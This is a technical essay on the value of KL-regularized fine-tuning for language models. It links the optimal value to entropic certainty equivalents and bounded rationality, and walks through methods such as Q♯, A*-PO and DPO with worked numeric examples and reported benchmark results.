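Dora's certainty equivalent is for a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning 1, and she cannot change the odds. Emil is risk-neutral and starts with the same 1% chance, but he may change the odds before the draw, with a penalty of 0.1 per nat of KL divergence from the original odds.

The most that Emil should pay for the menu is the maximum of average reward minus the cost of changing the odds. This is the maximum of the penalized objective, so his price is also 0.540. If he pays it, he then spends 0.456 to raise his chance of success from 1% to 99.6%. On average he wins 0.996 and breaks even.

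Dora and Emil pay the same price, but after a hundred purchases, Dora has spent 54 and won about 1. Emil has spent 99.6, including the cost of changing the odds, and won about 99.6.

A developer who fine-tunes a model that answers in a single response is in Emil's position, because training can change the probability of every token. V* is then the value of having the reference model and being able to modify it, with a penalty of β per nat of KL divergence. This equals Dora's certainty equivalent for one response from the unmodified model, but the developer does not need to share Dora's preferences.

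### The value of a decision when thinking is costly

Ortega and Braun worked out a version of the menu years before anyone fine-tuned language models this way. They were studying bounded rationality, which is how agents decide with limited time, information or computing power. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) gives the example of an antelope choosing a direction in which to flee. If it first compared every possible path, the predator would catch it.

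Ortega and Braun's agent starts with prior probabilities over its options and revises them by deliberating. It maximizes expected utility minus a penalty for deliberation, which is proportional to the KL divergence of the new probabilities from the prior. This is the penalized objective when the utility is the reward, the prior is the reference policy and the resource parameter is 1/β. They call a lottery together with a resource parameter a "bounded lottery", and their formula for its certainty equivalent is V*.

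A physical model of the cost is a piston that pushes a freely moving gas molecule into a fraction p of its box. At a constant temperature T, this takes kT log(1/p) of work, which is proportional to the information gained about the molecule's position. Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do useful work. The rest is unavailable because the exact motion of the particles is unknown. Ortega and Braun treat the available work as the physical counterpart of a certainty equivalent, since both discount a gain for uncertainty.

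*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) derives the cost from a model of search in which an agent draws options at random until one falls in a target set. The paper assumes that the cost of a target depends continuously on its probability p, is higher for less probable targets, and adds up when the agent narrows its options in stages. Only a multiple of log(1/p) meets these conditions, and 1/p is the average number of draws needed to hit the target.

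We can also calculate V* from the average number of draws needed for each response kept by the filter that reproduces the optimal policy. V* is the highest reward minus β times the logarithm of that number. In the pass/fail example, the filter needs 99.55 draws on average, so V* = 1 − 0.1 × log 99.55 ≈ 0.540. At this β, every tenfold increase in the number of draws lowers V* by 0.23.

The logarithmic cost is the weak point of this account. If each draw takes the same computing time, total time grows in proportion to the number of draws, not its logarithm. Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, describe the choice of cost function as the critical point of the framework. KL divergence follows if the total cost of a decision is the same whether the agent makes it in one step or several. In *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations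 That Reduce Uncertainty* (2019), Gottwald and Braun study a broader class of cost functions, under which splitting a decision into steps can lower the total. They suggest that KL divergence may be the minimum cost that any strategy must incur. With a different cost function, the optimal value would generally not be β log Z, and the match with exponential utility would be lost.

Fine-tuning doesn't depend on this argument, because the developer chooses the KL penalty and writes it into the objective. The penalty also doesn't measure the model's thinking time, since a trained model can sample from the new policy with about as much computation as it needed for the old one. The accounting, however, carries over exactly. Gottwald and Braun describe free energy as the guaranteed utility that would leave an agent indifferent between taking it and making a decision, after counting the resources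 used to decide. Emil's price for the menu fits that description.

In *Free Energy and the Generalized Optimality Equations for Sequential Decision Making*, Ortega and Braun (2012) say that the resource parameter can represent the number of samples an agent examines before picking the best, the agent's attitude to risk, or its degree of control over a random variable.

The sample-counting interpretation is hard to take literally. In the pass/fail example, 1/β is 10, but the best of ten reference responses is right only 9.6% of the time. Matching the optimal policy's 99.6% would take about 540 samples. Doubling every reward and β together would also halve 1/β without changing the optimal policy. Ortega and Braun prove that the tilted distribution and the distribution of the best sample converge as the parameter grows, but this is weak support because both concentrate on the best option. The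 control interpretation fits fine-tuning better. A smaller β reduces the penalty for changing the reference model's response probabilities, so the same reference model becomes more valuable.

### Who makes the choice

A backgammon program combines future outcomes by taking the maximum over its own moves, the average over dice rolls, and the minimum over its opponent's moves. Ortega and colleagues obtain all three from the formula β log E[exp(r/β)] by changing 1/β, which can differ at each point in a decision tree. A large positive 1/β gives the maximum, zero gives the average, and a large negative 1/β gives the minimum.

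The parameter is therefore positive when the agent or someone who shares its goals makes the choice, and negative when an opponent does. Ortega and Braun give the agent's action and the environment's response separate parameters. They call an agent risk-seeking when both are positive, because it treats the environment's response as if it were its own choice.

Ortega and colleagues apply a negative parameter to Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 puzzle. One box holds black and white balls in known proportions, and another holds them in unknown proportions. When drawing a black ball wins, people tend to choose the known box. When white wins instead, most of them still choose the known box, although no single belief about the unknown box justifies both choices. A decision tree can reproduce this pattern by treating the contents of the unknown box as an opponent's choice, so that the agent expects bad odds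 whichever colour wins.

The tilted distribution also has two meanings, since Ortega and Braun allow it to describe either an actor's choices or an observer's beliefs. The formula is the same for both. In the pass/fail example, an actor will succeed 99.6% of the time after changing its own behaviour, while an observer is extremely optimistic, believing that success has a 99.6% chance when it still happens 1% of the time.

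An agent's choices and overall value do not determine the sign of β. Ortega and colleagues show that an agent with a different parameter makes the same choices and assigns the same overall value if its rewards are rescaled around the certainty equivalent. In the example, replacing β = 0.1 with −0.1 requires changing the rewards to 0.08 for a right response and 1.08 for a wrong one. An agent that minimizes with those rewards is indistinguishable from one that maximizes with the original rewards. Fine-tuning avoids this ambiguity because the developer knows the rewards. Other interpretations are possible even when the sign is fixed. For example, *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) interprets the same maximization as a game against an imaginary adversary.

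### Is 0.54 a reckless price?

For the ticket, most people would say yes, because Dora gets back less than 2% of what she spends, on average. She is not irrational under expected utility theory, though, since her preferences are consistent. The optimistic observer buys the same ticket for a worse reason, acting as though the chance of winning were 99.6%, while Dora knows it is 1%.

A risk-neutral buyer who pays 0.54 for the menu breaks even only by changing the odds in the best possible way, so 0.54 is the highest price worth paying. If training falls short of that optimum, Emil has overpaid by the regret of the policy he ends up with, which is 0.201 at a 50% success rate. If training never finds a right answer and leaves the policy unchanged, he has paid 0.54 for something worth 0.01.

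Emil's price is also right only if he can change the odds. Suppose that the model can answer only if a search engine returns a particular page, which happens 1% of the time whatever query the model writes. Changing the token probabilities then doesn't improve the odds, and the menu is worth 0.01 to him. Applying β log E[exp(r/β)] to the final reward would still give 0.54, but someone who paid that would be buying a gamble with fixed odds, as Dora does.

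## How the value passes from token to token, and how training methods use it

So far V* has been the value of a prompt alone. A language model generates its response one token at a time, and every partial response also has its own optimal value. Some training methods learn these values or estimate them from samples, and another compares responses so that the values cancel.

### The soft Bellman equation

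*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) describes a decision process that assigns the reward for the whole response to the end-of-sequence token and zero reward to every other token.

The KL penalty adds up token by token. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) note in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* that the divergence between two policies' response distributions is the expected sum of the divergences between their next-token distributions. Penalizing each token therefore gives the same objective as penalizing the whole response, as long as later tokens count as much as earlier ones.

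Let s be a prefix, meaning the prompt and the tokens written so far. V*(s) is the highest expected reward minus KL penalty that any policy can achieve from s onwards, and Q*(s, a) is the value of writing token a next and continuing optimally. Choosing the next-token distribution is a small version of the original problem, with Q* in place of the reward:

V*(s) = max over π of E_{a∼π}[Q*(s, a)] − β KL(π(·|s)‖π_ref(·|s)).

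The solution is again an exponential tilt, this time of the reference policy's next-token distribution:

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp([Q*(s, a) − V*(s)]/β)

V*(s) = β log E_{a∼π_ref}[exp(Q*(s, a)/β)].

The formula for V* is the soft Bellman equation. An ordinary Bellman equation takes the maximum of Q* over the available actions, and the soft V* approaches that maximum as β approaches zero.

### Why the recursion unrolls

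In a general decision process, an action can lead to several next states, and Q* contains an average of V* over them. When a model writes text, token a after prefix s always leads to the prefix sa. So Q*(s, a) is simply V*(sa), or the reward if a ends the response. Substituting this into the soft Bellman equation and exponentiating both sides gives

exp(V*(s)/β) = E_{a∼π_ref}[exp(V*(sa)/β)].

The exponentiated value of a prefix is a plain average of the exponentiated values one token later. Each of those is an average over the token after that, and averages of averages combine into one average over complete responses. Continuing to the end of the response gives

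V*(s) = β log E_ref[exp(r/β) | s],

where the expectation covers the ways in which the reference model could finish the response from s.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) state this as a theorem in *Q♯* and credit earlier work going back to Piché and colleagues in 2018. V*(s) is therefore the entropic certainty equivalent of the reward that the reference model would earn by finishing the response from s, so we can calculate the value of optimal behaviour from s without finding the optimal policy.

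The derivation depends on each token leading to only one possible next state. If there were several, the exponential of Q* would contain an average of their values, and the exponential of an average is generally smaller than the average of the exponentials.

### A tree with two branches

Suppose a model starts its response with either A or B, and the reference policy picks each half the time. A leads to a safe partial answer with a reward of 0.5. B leads to an attempt at the full solution, which earns a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. The reference policy completes it correctly 1% of the time. Let β = 0.1.

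After A, the reward is certain, so the value is 0.5. After B, the problem is the same as the pass/fail example, so the value is 0.540. At the start, the exponentiated value is the average of exp(5) ≈ 148.4 and 221.3, which is 184.8. This gives V* = 0.1 × log 184.8 ≈ 0.522.

| Position | Mean reward if the reference finishes | V* |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.255 | 0.522 |
| After A | 0.500 | 0.500 |
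| After B | 0.010 | 0.540 |

The optimal policy picks B with probability 221.3/(148.4 + 221.3) ≈ 60%, and then succeeds 99.6% of the time. Its mean reward is about 0.797. Its divergence from the reference is 2.75 nats, and subtracting the resulting penalty of 0.275 leaves 0.522. Tilting the three complete responses directly gives the same policy, with probabilities of 40.1% for A, 59.6% for a correct attempt and 0.3% for a wrong one.

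B is slightly more valuable than A, even though the reference policy almost always fails after B, because the optimal policy will finish the attempt differently. This depends on the model choosing every branch. If chance outside the model's control decided whether the attempt succeeded, B would be worth 0.01.

The first choice is sensitive to β. The two branches have equal value at β ≈ 0.109, and the optimal policy prefers A when β is higher. At β = 0.05, it picks B 99.5% of the time.

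### Learning the reference model's rewards

Zhou and colleagues' method, Q♯, keeps the reference model's weights fixed and trains a second, smaller model to steer it. When rewards are pass/fail, the second model estimates the probability p that the reference will reach a right answer if a given token comes next. Q♯ multiplies that token's probability under the reference by 1 − p + p exp(1/β), then rescales the results to get the steered policy. For other kinds of reward, the second model learns the whole distribution of final rewards, for example as a histogram.

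Ordinary supervised learning is enough to learn the distribution of rewards under the reference policy, because that distribution never changes. In most other methods that learn values, the target changes whenever the policy improves. The learned distribution doesn't depend on β, so developers can change β after training.

The training data has to cover the prefixes that a steered model will reach, including some that the reference seldom reaches. Zhou and colleagues therefore have the steered model write the opening of a response, up to a random point, and have the reference finish it. The final reward serves as the training label for every position after the switch. They found no major improvement beyond two rounds of this.

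Earlier methods, including controlled decoding (Mudgal et al., 2023), multiply a token's probability by the exponential of the mean of r/β over the reference policy's continuations, whereas the optimal policy requires the mean of the exponential of r/β. The two agree when the reward after a token is certain. When it is uncertain, the mean reward undervalues the token because it is calculated as if the reference policy will make all the remaining choices.

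In the tree, steering by the mean gives A a weight of 148.4 and B a weight of exp(0.1) ≈ 1.1, so the model picks B only 0.7% of the time. The mean reward is then 0.504 and the penalized objective is 0.435. Leaving the first choice at even odds and tilting only the second would raise the objective to 0.520, so steering the first choice by the mean is worse than not steering it at all.

Lowering β makes the error worse. Zhou and colleagues prove this for a similar tree with a sure reward of 0.1 on the left and a 5% chance of 1 on the right. As β approaches zero, steering by the mean always goes left and earns 0.1, while the optimal policy goes right and earns 1. They also argue that steering by the mean can end up further from the reference, but their formula for the optimal policy's divergence includes only the first choice. It leaves out the log 20 ≈ 3 nats added by turning a 5% chance of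 success into a certainty.

The experiments with Q♯ start with a puzzle on which language models are known to learn a bad shortcut. In a star graph, several paths lead out from a central node, and the model has to write the path that ends at a given goal. Ordinary next-token training teaches it to pick a first node at random and follow that path to its end, so with five paths it is right 20% of the time. REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm that raises the probability of rewarded responses, never exceeded the shortcut's accuracy, while Q♯ came close to 100%.

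According to the formula, tilting a reference that is right 20% of the time gives 99.98% accuracy at β = 0.1, so REINFORCE failed to find a policy that scores very well on the objective. But the puzzle doesn't show that Q♯ uses the right value, because steering by the mean did about as well. This is probably because the reference reliably follows whichever path it starts on, so after the first node the reward is nearly certain and the mean is nearly equal to V*.

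The two methods differ more clearly on mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and on 500 problems from MATH, a harder set from high-school competitions. The steering model has 1 billion parameters and β is 0.1. The numbers in brackets are KL divergences from the reference.

| Test and reference model | Reference alone | Steered by mean reward | Q♯ |
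|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 69.1% | 77.8% (6.39) | 78.4% (2.65) |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 82.9% | 84.5% (7.43) | 85.1% (3.67) |
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 25.4% | 24.9% (15.27) | 27.1% (7.14) |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 8B | 43.9% | 45.3% (26.8) | 46.7% (8.69) |

Q♯ is only 0.6 to 2.2 percentage points more accurate, but it stays much closer to the reference policy. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of value, because Q♯ also collects new data as it trains and uses a different loss function. The same small model can also steer the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, raising its accuracy on MATH from 60.6% to 63.1%. A 3-billion-parameter version raised it to 64.1%.

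### Estimating the value from samples

A*-PO, the method of Brantley and colleagues, needs V* only at the prompt. Its first stage estimates this value from eight reference responses per prompt, as described earlier. The second stage trains the model, using the fact that the optimal policy satisfies β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] = r(x, y) − V*(x) for every response. The model generates one response to each prompt, and training reduces the squared difference between the two sides of this equation, with the model in place of π* and the estimate in place of V*.

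With an exact V*, the optimal policy makes this loss zero for any responses the model samples. One response per prompt is enough because V* serves as the baseline. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, gets its baseline by comparing several responses to the same prompt, while PPO, an older algorithm, trains a separate network to predict the reward.

The savings are clear, and the gains in accuracy are small. On MATH problems with a 7-billion-parameter model:

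| Method | Accuracy | Training time (hours) | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained reference | 62.8% | – | – |
| PPO | 74.4% | 20.5 | 0.133 |
| GRPO | 73.2% | 20.2 | 0.172 |
| A*-PO | 76.2% | 11.0 | 0.078 |

With models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, all the methods scored within about a point of each other. In a test with long chains of reasoning, A*-PO averaged 21.6% on four sets of competition problems after 49 hours of training. PPO averaged 21.5% after 88 hours, and GRPO averaged 21.0% after 90 hours.

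Estimating V* is hardest when successes are rare. In Brantley and colleagues' bound on the final loss of reward, the term from estimation error grows with the smaller of exp(1/β) − 1 and 1/v, where v is the reference's lowest success rate on any prompt. When 1/v is smaller, a success rate ten times lower requires a hundred times as many samples to keep that term the same. For the pass/fail example at β = 0.1, about a thousand samples would typically put the estimate within 0.03 of the true value, 0.540.

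The bound also helps explain the choice of β = 1/2 in the first stage. With that value, exp(1/β) − 1 is only about 6.4, so the error stays limited no matter how rare successes are. But the estimate is then for a different objective from the one in the second stage, where β is 0.001.

That mismatch does limited harm if every update uses fresh samples from the current model. The average gradient of the squared loss is then proportional to the gradient of the penalized objective, whatever number stands in for V*. The number is the same for every response to a prompt, so it shifts all their scores equally and affects only how noisy the updates are. A better estimate still helps in practice. When Brantley and colleagues varied the number of reference responses from 1 to 32, accuracy rose at first and levelled off at about eight.

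Dropping every problem that the reference policy got wrong in all eight attempts cut training time by 28% and slightly raised accuracy. The filter also discards most problems with a 1% success rate, although at small β these are among those with the most to gain in principle.

*Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates Q* with the logits of the model being trained, the raw scores that the model turns into token probabilities. Each token then has an error, the amount by which its scores violate the soft Bellman equation. Adding up the errors along a response cancels the values of the intermediate prefixes, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The result is the same kind of equation as in A*-PO, with the value of the prompt computed from the logits.

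Yuan and colleagues prove that their method converges to a near-optimal policy even when the training responses come from other policies, as long as the network can represent the solution. On six sets of math problems, its average score was 1.3 percentage points higher than GRPO's. It also outperformed PPO with 22.5% less training time.

### Making the value cancel

Direct preference optimization (DPO) avoids estimating V*. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one that raters preferred. The usual procedure fits a reward model to the labels and then runs reinforcement learning, but DPO replaces both steps with a single supervised one.

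It relies on the fact that comparing two responses to the same prompt removes Z from the formula for the optimal policy. Solving for the reward gap gives

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = β log[π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)] − β log[π*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)].

The Bradley–Terry model predicts the raters' choice from this gap alone, and every term on the right-hand side is a probability that a language model can compute. DPO substitutes the model being trained for π* and adjusts its weights to fit the predicted preferences to the labels.

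Suppose training has made the preferred response twice as likely as under the reference, and the rejected response half as likely. At β = 1 the implied reward gap is log 4 ≈ 1.39, which predicts that raters choose the preferred response 80% of the time. At β = 0.1 the gap is 0.139 and the prediction is only 53%. To predict 80% at that β, training would have to shift the odds between the two responses by a factor of about a million.

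Because V* cancels, comparisons also cannot be used to recover it. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt moves V* by that constant, but Rafailov and colleagues prove that this changes neither the preferences nor the optimal policy.

DPO in effect fixes the missing constant by convention. The reward implied by a trained model is β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], and the average of π/π_ref over the reference's responses is 1, so the implied reward has a certainty equivalent of β log 1 = 0 on every prompt. Enough comparisons can identify how far V* exceeds the reference's mean reward, since adding a constant to the reward moves both equally.

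A finite set of comparisons fixes only the relative odds within the pairs it contains. The probability of both responses in a pair can fall while the gap between them grows, with the lost probability going to responses nobody rated. In the star-graph experiment, DPO lowered the probability of both the right and wrong paths, and its accuracy fell to zero.

The cancellation works token by token as well. As Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) show in *From r to Q*, the optimal policy satisfies

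β log[π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] = V*(sa) − V*(s)

for every token before the last, and for the last one the reward replaces V*(sa). Adding this up along a response leaves the reward minus V* at the prompt, which is the same for both responses in a pair.

The equation assigns each token a share of the credit. In the tree, choosing B raises the value from 0.522 to 0.540, so that choice gets a credit of 0.018. Completing the attempt correctly gets 0.460, and completing it incorrectly gets −0.540. A developer could use these numbers to see where a response went wrong, even though the raters judged only whole responses.

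Any language model is optimal for some reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that reward functions and optimal Q* functions correspond one to one, so a model's token probabilities always imply a set of values. These values reflect the reward the model learned, which may differ from the one the raters intended.

### How close training gets to the optimum

Measuring a policy's regret, β KL(π‖π*), requires Z, which nobody can compute exactly for a realistic model. According to *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026), under its assumptions, regret near the optimum scales with the square of the error in the model's parameters, so halving a small error cuts the regret to about a quarter. A developer can't determine the size of the error from this relationship.

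Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) bounded log Z on small models in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*. Their method generates many responses in parallel and uses a learned estimate of E_ref[exp(r/β) | s] to repeatedly copy promising prefixes and drop the others. This gives a lower bound on log Z. Adding an exact sample from π*, which can be obtained in small tasks by filtering the reference model's output, gives an upper bound.

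They used these bounds to find how far models trained with PPO were from the tilted target. The reward was the logarithm of a probability, with β = 1.

| Task | KL(π‖π*) after PPO (nats) |
|---|---|
| Toxic stories, TinyStories 33M | 0.98 |
| One-star reviews, GPT-2 Medium | 1.04 |
| Filling in text before a given ending, TinyStories 33M | 19.37 |

A divergence of 1 nat means that the model's typical responses are about 2.7 times as likely as they should be. At 19.37 nats the factor is about 260 million, so PPO was far from the target on the third task. Another algorithm, which learned from exact samples of the target, reached a divergence of 13.27 nats, so the size of the network wasn't the only problem. These models are tiny by current standards, and the results may not carry over to large ones.

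Results on larger models give indirect evidence that some methods do not reach the optimum. No policy can earn a higher mean reward than a tilt of the reference without diverging further from the reference. So if one method gets more reward at a lower divergence than another, the second has not reached the optimum for any β. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) reports that, for Qwen2-7B on three datasets, pulling the model toward a blend of the reference and the current policy earned more reward at a lower divergence than the established methods did. The comparison of A*-PO with GRPO at 7 billion parameters gives similar evidence.

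A comparison is less informative when two methods tie, because both could be equally far from the optimum. Brown and colleagues found that PPO and their own value-based algorithm reached similar combinations of reward and divergence with a 1-billion-parameter model, and the differences were mostly noise.

Some programs may not be optimizing toward the tilt. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis that found several common ways of coding the KL penalty are biased. One bias arises when an older copy of the model wrote the training responses and the code doesn't correct for this.

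Theoretical results on the speed of learning are more encouraging, at least for large β. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) analyzes an algorithm that deliberately tries responses whose reward is uncertain. The number of samples it needs to get within ε of the optimal value grows in proportion to 1/(βε), apart from logarithmic factors, whereas earlier bounds grew with 1/ε². Ignoring other factors, the new rate is better only when ε is smaller than β, so at β = 0.001 it helps only if the target error is below 0.001.

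With pass/fail rewards at β = 0.1, the formula for the optimum limits the optimal policy's divergence from the reference to 6.7 nats on any prompt, reached when the reference succeeds about once in 2,400 attempts. Q♯ averaged 7.14 and 8.69 nats on MATH, both above that limit. On GSM8K with Llama 3, its divergence is below the limit, but subtracting the penalty from its accuracy gives 0.784 − 0.265 = 0.519, while the unmodified reference scores 0.691. Taken at face value, the results show that Q♯ scored worse than the reference on the penalized objective in all four comparisons. Small errors in the steering model may add up over hundreds of tokens, and the sampling settings, which cut off unlikely tokens, may also have affected the measured divergence.

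A*-PO's trained policy improves on the reference less than the exact tilt would. At β = 0.001, the tilt multiplies the odds of success by exp(1000), so it would answer practically every MATH problem correctly, while the trained 7-billion-parameter model gets 76.2% right. The KL penalty can't explain the gap, since it would be only about 0.005 on a problem that the reference solves 1% of the time. The formula gives the best policy for each prompt separately, but the network was trained on 7,500 problems and tested on new ones.

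## Why risk attitude drops out when the model chooses every token

Emil, who bought the menu in the pass/fail example, was risk-neutral. At β = 0.1 he raised his chance of success from 1% to 99.6%, as the optimal policy does. A cautious buyer would choose exactly the same odds, and so would a buyer with a moderate taste for gambling, as long as five premises hold:

- The current text and the chosen token fix the next state.
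- The finished response fixes the reward.
- The policy can be any distribution over responses.
- The KL penalty applies to that same distribution, response by response.
- The policy is at its optimum.

### Every response has the same penalized return

The penalized return of a response is its reward minus its own share of the KL penalty:

G(y) = r(y) − β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)].

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, call this quantity a "pseudo-reward". Its average over the policy's responses is the penalized objective J(π). Solving the formula for π* for the reward gave r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z, so under the optimal policy

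G(y) = β log Z.

This is the same for every response, whatever its reward.

This holds for both outcomes of the pass/fail example. Training makes a right response 99.55 times as likely as before, so its share of the penalty is 0.1 × log 99.55 ≈ 0.460, which leaves 1 − 0.460 = 0.540. A wrong response becomes about 1/221 as likely, so its share of the penalty is 0.1 × log(1/221) ≈ −0.540, and subtracting that from a reward of 0 also gives 0.540. Because the two results are equal, if Emil pays the penalty response by response, he breaks even on every purchase, not just on average.

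A guaranteed amount has the same certainty equivalent under every risk attitude. Ann, Ben, Carla and Dora value a lottery ticket differently, but they all value a guaranteed 0.540 at 0.540.

The converse is also true. If a policy can produce every response that the reference can, and all of them have the same penalized return c, then π(y) = π_ref(y) exp((r(y) − c)/β). Since probabilities sum to 1, c must be β log Z, so the policy is π*. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025) builds a training loss on this property. The loss resembles A*-PO's, but it estimates log Z from the training batch instead of from reference responses.

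However, a policy can have equal penalized returns on all the responses it samples and still not be optimal. In the hard problem, the reference policy gives a correct textbook solution 0.9% of the time and a correct but unusual one 0.1% of the time. A policy that always gives the unusual solution has a constant penalized return of 1 − 0.1 × log 1,000 ≈ 0.309, below the optimum of 0.540. Its samples don't show this shortfall because they never include the other responses, whose returns would differ.

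### One policy for a whole family of risk attitudes

Because the return under π* is constant, all risk attitudes assign π* the same value. A risk-seeking attitude might still favor another policy, but Ito and Kashima (2024) show in *Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence* that π* is optimal for a wide range of attitudes.

Their result concerns costs, but it translates directly into rewards. Let b be the risk parameter, positive for risk aversion and negative for risk-seeking. The certainty equivalent of a policy's penalized return is

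C_b(π) = −(1/b) log E_π[exp(−bG)],

which approaches J(π) as b approaches zero. Ito and Kashima prove that when the dynamics are deterministic, the policy that maximizes J also maximizes C_b for every b above −1/β. They assume a uniform reference, but their costs can be any function of state and action, so counting β log π_ref as part of the reward extends the theorem to any reference policy.

For complete responses, the proof takes two lines. The formula for π* lets us write the penalized return of any policy as G = β log Z − β log(π/π*). Substituting this into C_b gives

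C_b(π) = β log Z − β D_α(π‖π*), with α = 1 + βb.

D_α is the Rényi divergence of order α, defined as log E_π[(π/π*)^(α−1)] / (α − 1). It approaches KL divergence as α approaches 1, so the risk-neutral case is the identity J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*). For any positive order, the Rényi divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so π* is the unique optimum for every risk attitude with α > 0.

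Ito and Kashima work backwards one step at a time. In their version of the soft Bellman equation, the risk parameter appears only in the average over possible next states. When a token leads to a single next state, that average has one term and the parameter disappears.

Control theorists already knew that risk attitude is irrelevant in a deterministic system without a penalty, because the best policy doesn't need to randomize and so carries no risk. With the penalty, the best policy does randomize, but Ito and Kashima stress that this randomness still has no effect on risk sensitivity.

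The table gives C_b for three policies in the pass/fail example at β = 0.1. Each policy keeps the reference policy's relative probabilities among right responses and among wrong ones.

| Success rate | b = 10 (risk-averse) | b → 0 (risk-neutral) | b = −5 (risk-seeking) | b = −10 (boundary) | b = −20 (past the boundary) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (reference) | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.181 | 0.540 | 0.770 |
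| 50% | 0.137 | 0.339 | 0.483 | 0.540 | 0.574 |
| 99.6% (optimal) | 0.540 | 0.540 | 0.540 | 0.540 | 0.540 |

The optimal policy is worth 0.540 to every buyer, regardless of risk attitude. The other two policies lose less value as the buyer becomes more risk-seeking, and they lose none at b = −10.

The result holds even though prompts are random and the model doesn't choose them, because the policy can respond to each prompt separately, and raising the certainty equivalent for one prompt raises it for the whole mixture. Risk attitude does change the mixture's value. If half of the prompts have V* = 0.540 and half have V* = 0.931, a risk-neutral buyer values the mixture at 0.735 and a buyer with b = 10 values it at 0.607, but both choose π* on every prompt.

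### The boundary

At b = −1/β, the certainty equivalent is β log E_π[exp(G/β)]. Writing out the average shows why the policies tie:

E_π[exp(G/β)] = Σ π(y) × [π_ref(y)/π(y)] × exp(r(y)/β) = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) = Z.

The policy cancels at this point, so every policy with full support (one that can produce every response the reference can) has the same value, β log Z. Li and Turner (2016) prove the equivalent result for Bayesian inference in *Rényi Divergence Variational Inference*. At order zero, their bound on the log evidence is exact for every approximation that covers the posterior's support.

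Dora's risk parameter is exactly −1/β. The untrained reference incurs no KL penalty, so its penalized return is its raw reward, and the 0.540 in its row of the boundary column is her price for the lottery ticket. The match between V* and her certainty equivalent is therefore one instance of the tie. If she could choose from Emil's menu and the penalty were deducted from each response's reward, she would have no reason to change the odds. Her risk attitude gives the correct optimal value, but it cannot explain why training moves the model to π*.

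Past the boundary the ranking reverses, and π* becomes the worst full-support policy. Li and Turner show that for negative orders the bound lies above the log evidence instead of below it. The problem then has no best policy, because a sufficiently risk-seeking agent can always raise its certainty equivalent by making success rarer. With b = −20, a policy that succeeds once in a million attempts has a certainty equivalent of 1.23, more than the highest possible reward. Its rare right response earns the reward of 1 plus a rebate of 0.92 from the KL penalty, because the response is 10,000 times less likely than under the reference.

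### When the penalty sits outside the gamble

The argument fails if a search engine or a user adds random text, or if the reward for a given response is uncertain. It can also fail for a single response with an exact reward.

Risk attitude cancels out only if each response carries its own share of the penalty. Suppose instead that every response carries the average penalty, β KL(π‖π_ref), and Emil applies his risk attitude only to the reward. If he is risk-neutral, nothing changes, because only averages matter to him. With b = −5, he would stop at a success rate of about 45%. He already values a 45% chance of winning 1 at 0.84, so he has little reason to accept a larger penalty for more certainty. With b = 10, he would raise the success rate to almost 100%.

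Ito and Kashima also study an objective that replaces the log-probability in each state with a Rényi entropy, which depends on the whole distribution of actions. With this objective, the value of later states depends on the risk parameter even when the dynamics are deterministic, so the risk parameter can also affect earlier choices.

A similar complication arises in continuous-time control. In *Equivalence Between Continuous-Time Risk-Sensitive Control and Rényi Divergence Minimization*, Kataoka, Teranishi and Fujisaki (2026) use a quadratic control cost, which corresponds to the average rate at which KL divergence accumulates, not to the log ratio of the realized path. They prove that risk-sensitive control is equivalent to minimizing a Rényi divergence of order α if the weight on the control cost is divided by α. For a risk-averse controller with α = 2, the weight must therefore be half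 its value in the risk-neutral problem. Under this equivalence, changing the risk attitude also changes the weight on the control cost.

The biased KL penalty implementations mentioned earlier can also break the link between the policy and its penalty. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compares several configurations. When the training responses come from the current policy, only the one that subtracts the sampled log ratio from the reward gives an unbiased gradient for the divergence over whole responses. Two of the others led to instability or collapse in some runs.

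The bias can remove the KL penalty's effect entirely. For responses sampled from the current policy, the gradient of log π(y) averages to zero because probabilities must sum to 1. Differentiating the log ratio directly in the loss therefore produces no average pull toward the reference, so on average the run optimizes the raw reward, regardless of its nominal β. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) reports runs that trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics with an incorrect estimate that enforces no KL regularization. For a given divergence from the reference, these runs gained the least reward, whatever the value of β.

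### Policies that cannot reach the tilt

If a network cannot represent π*, training produces a different policy, and the penalized return then varies between responses. *Bayesian brains and the Rényi divergence* (2021) makes the general point that, in approximate inference, different orders of divergence can give different answers only when the target lies outside the family of available approximations.

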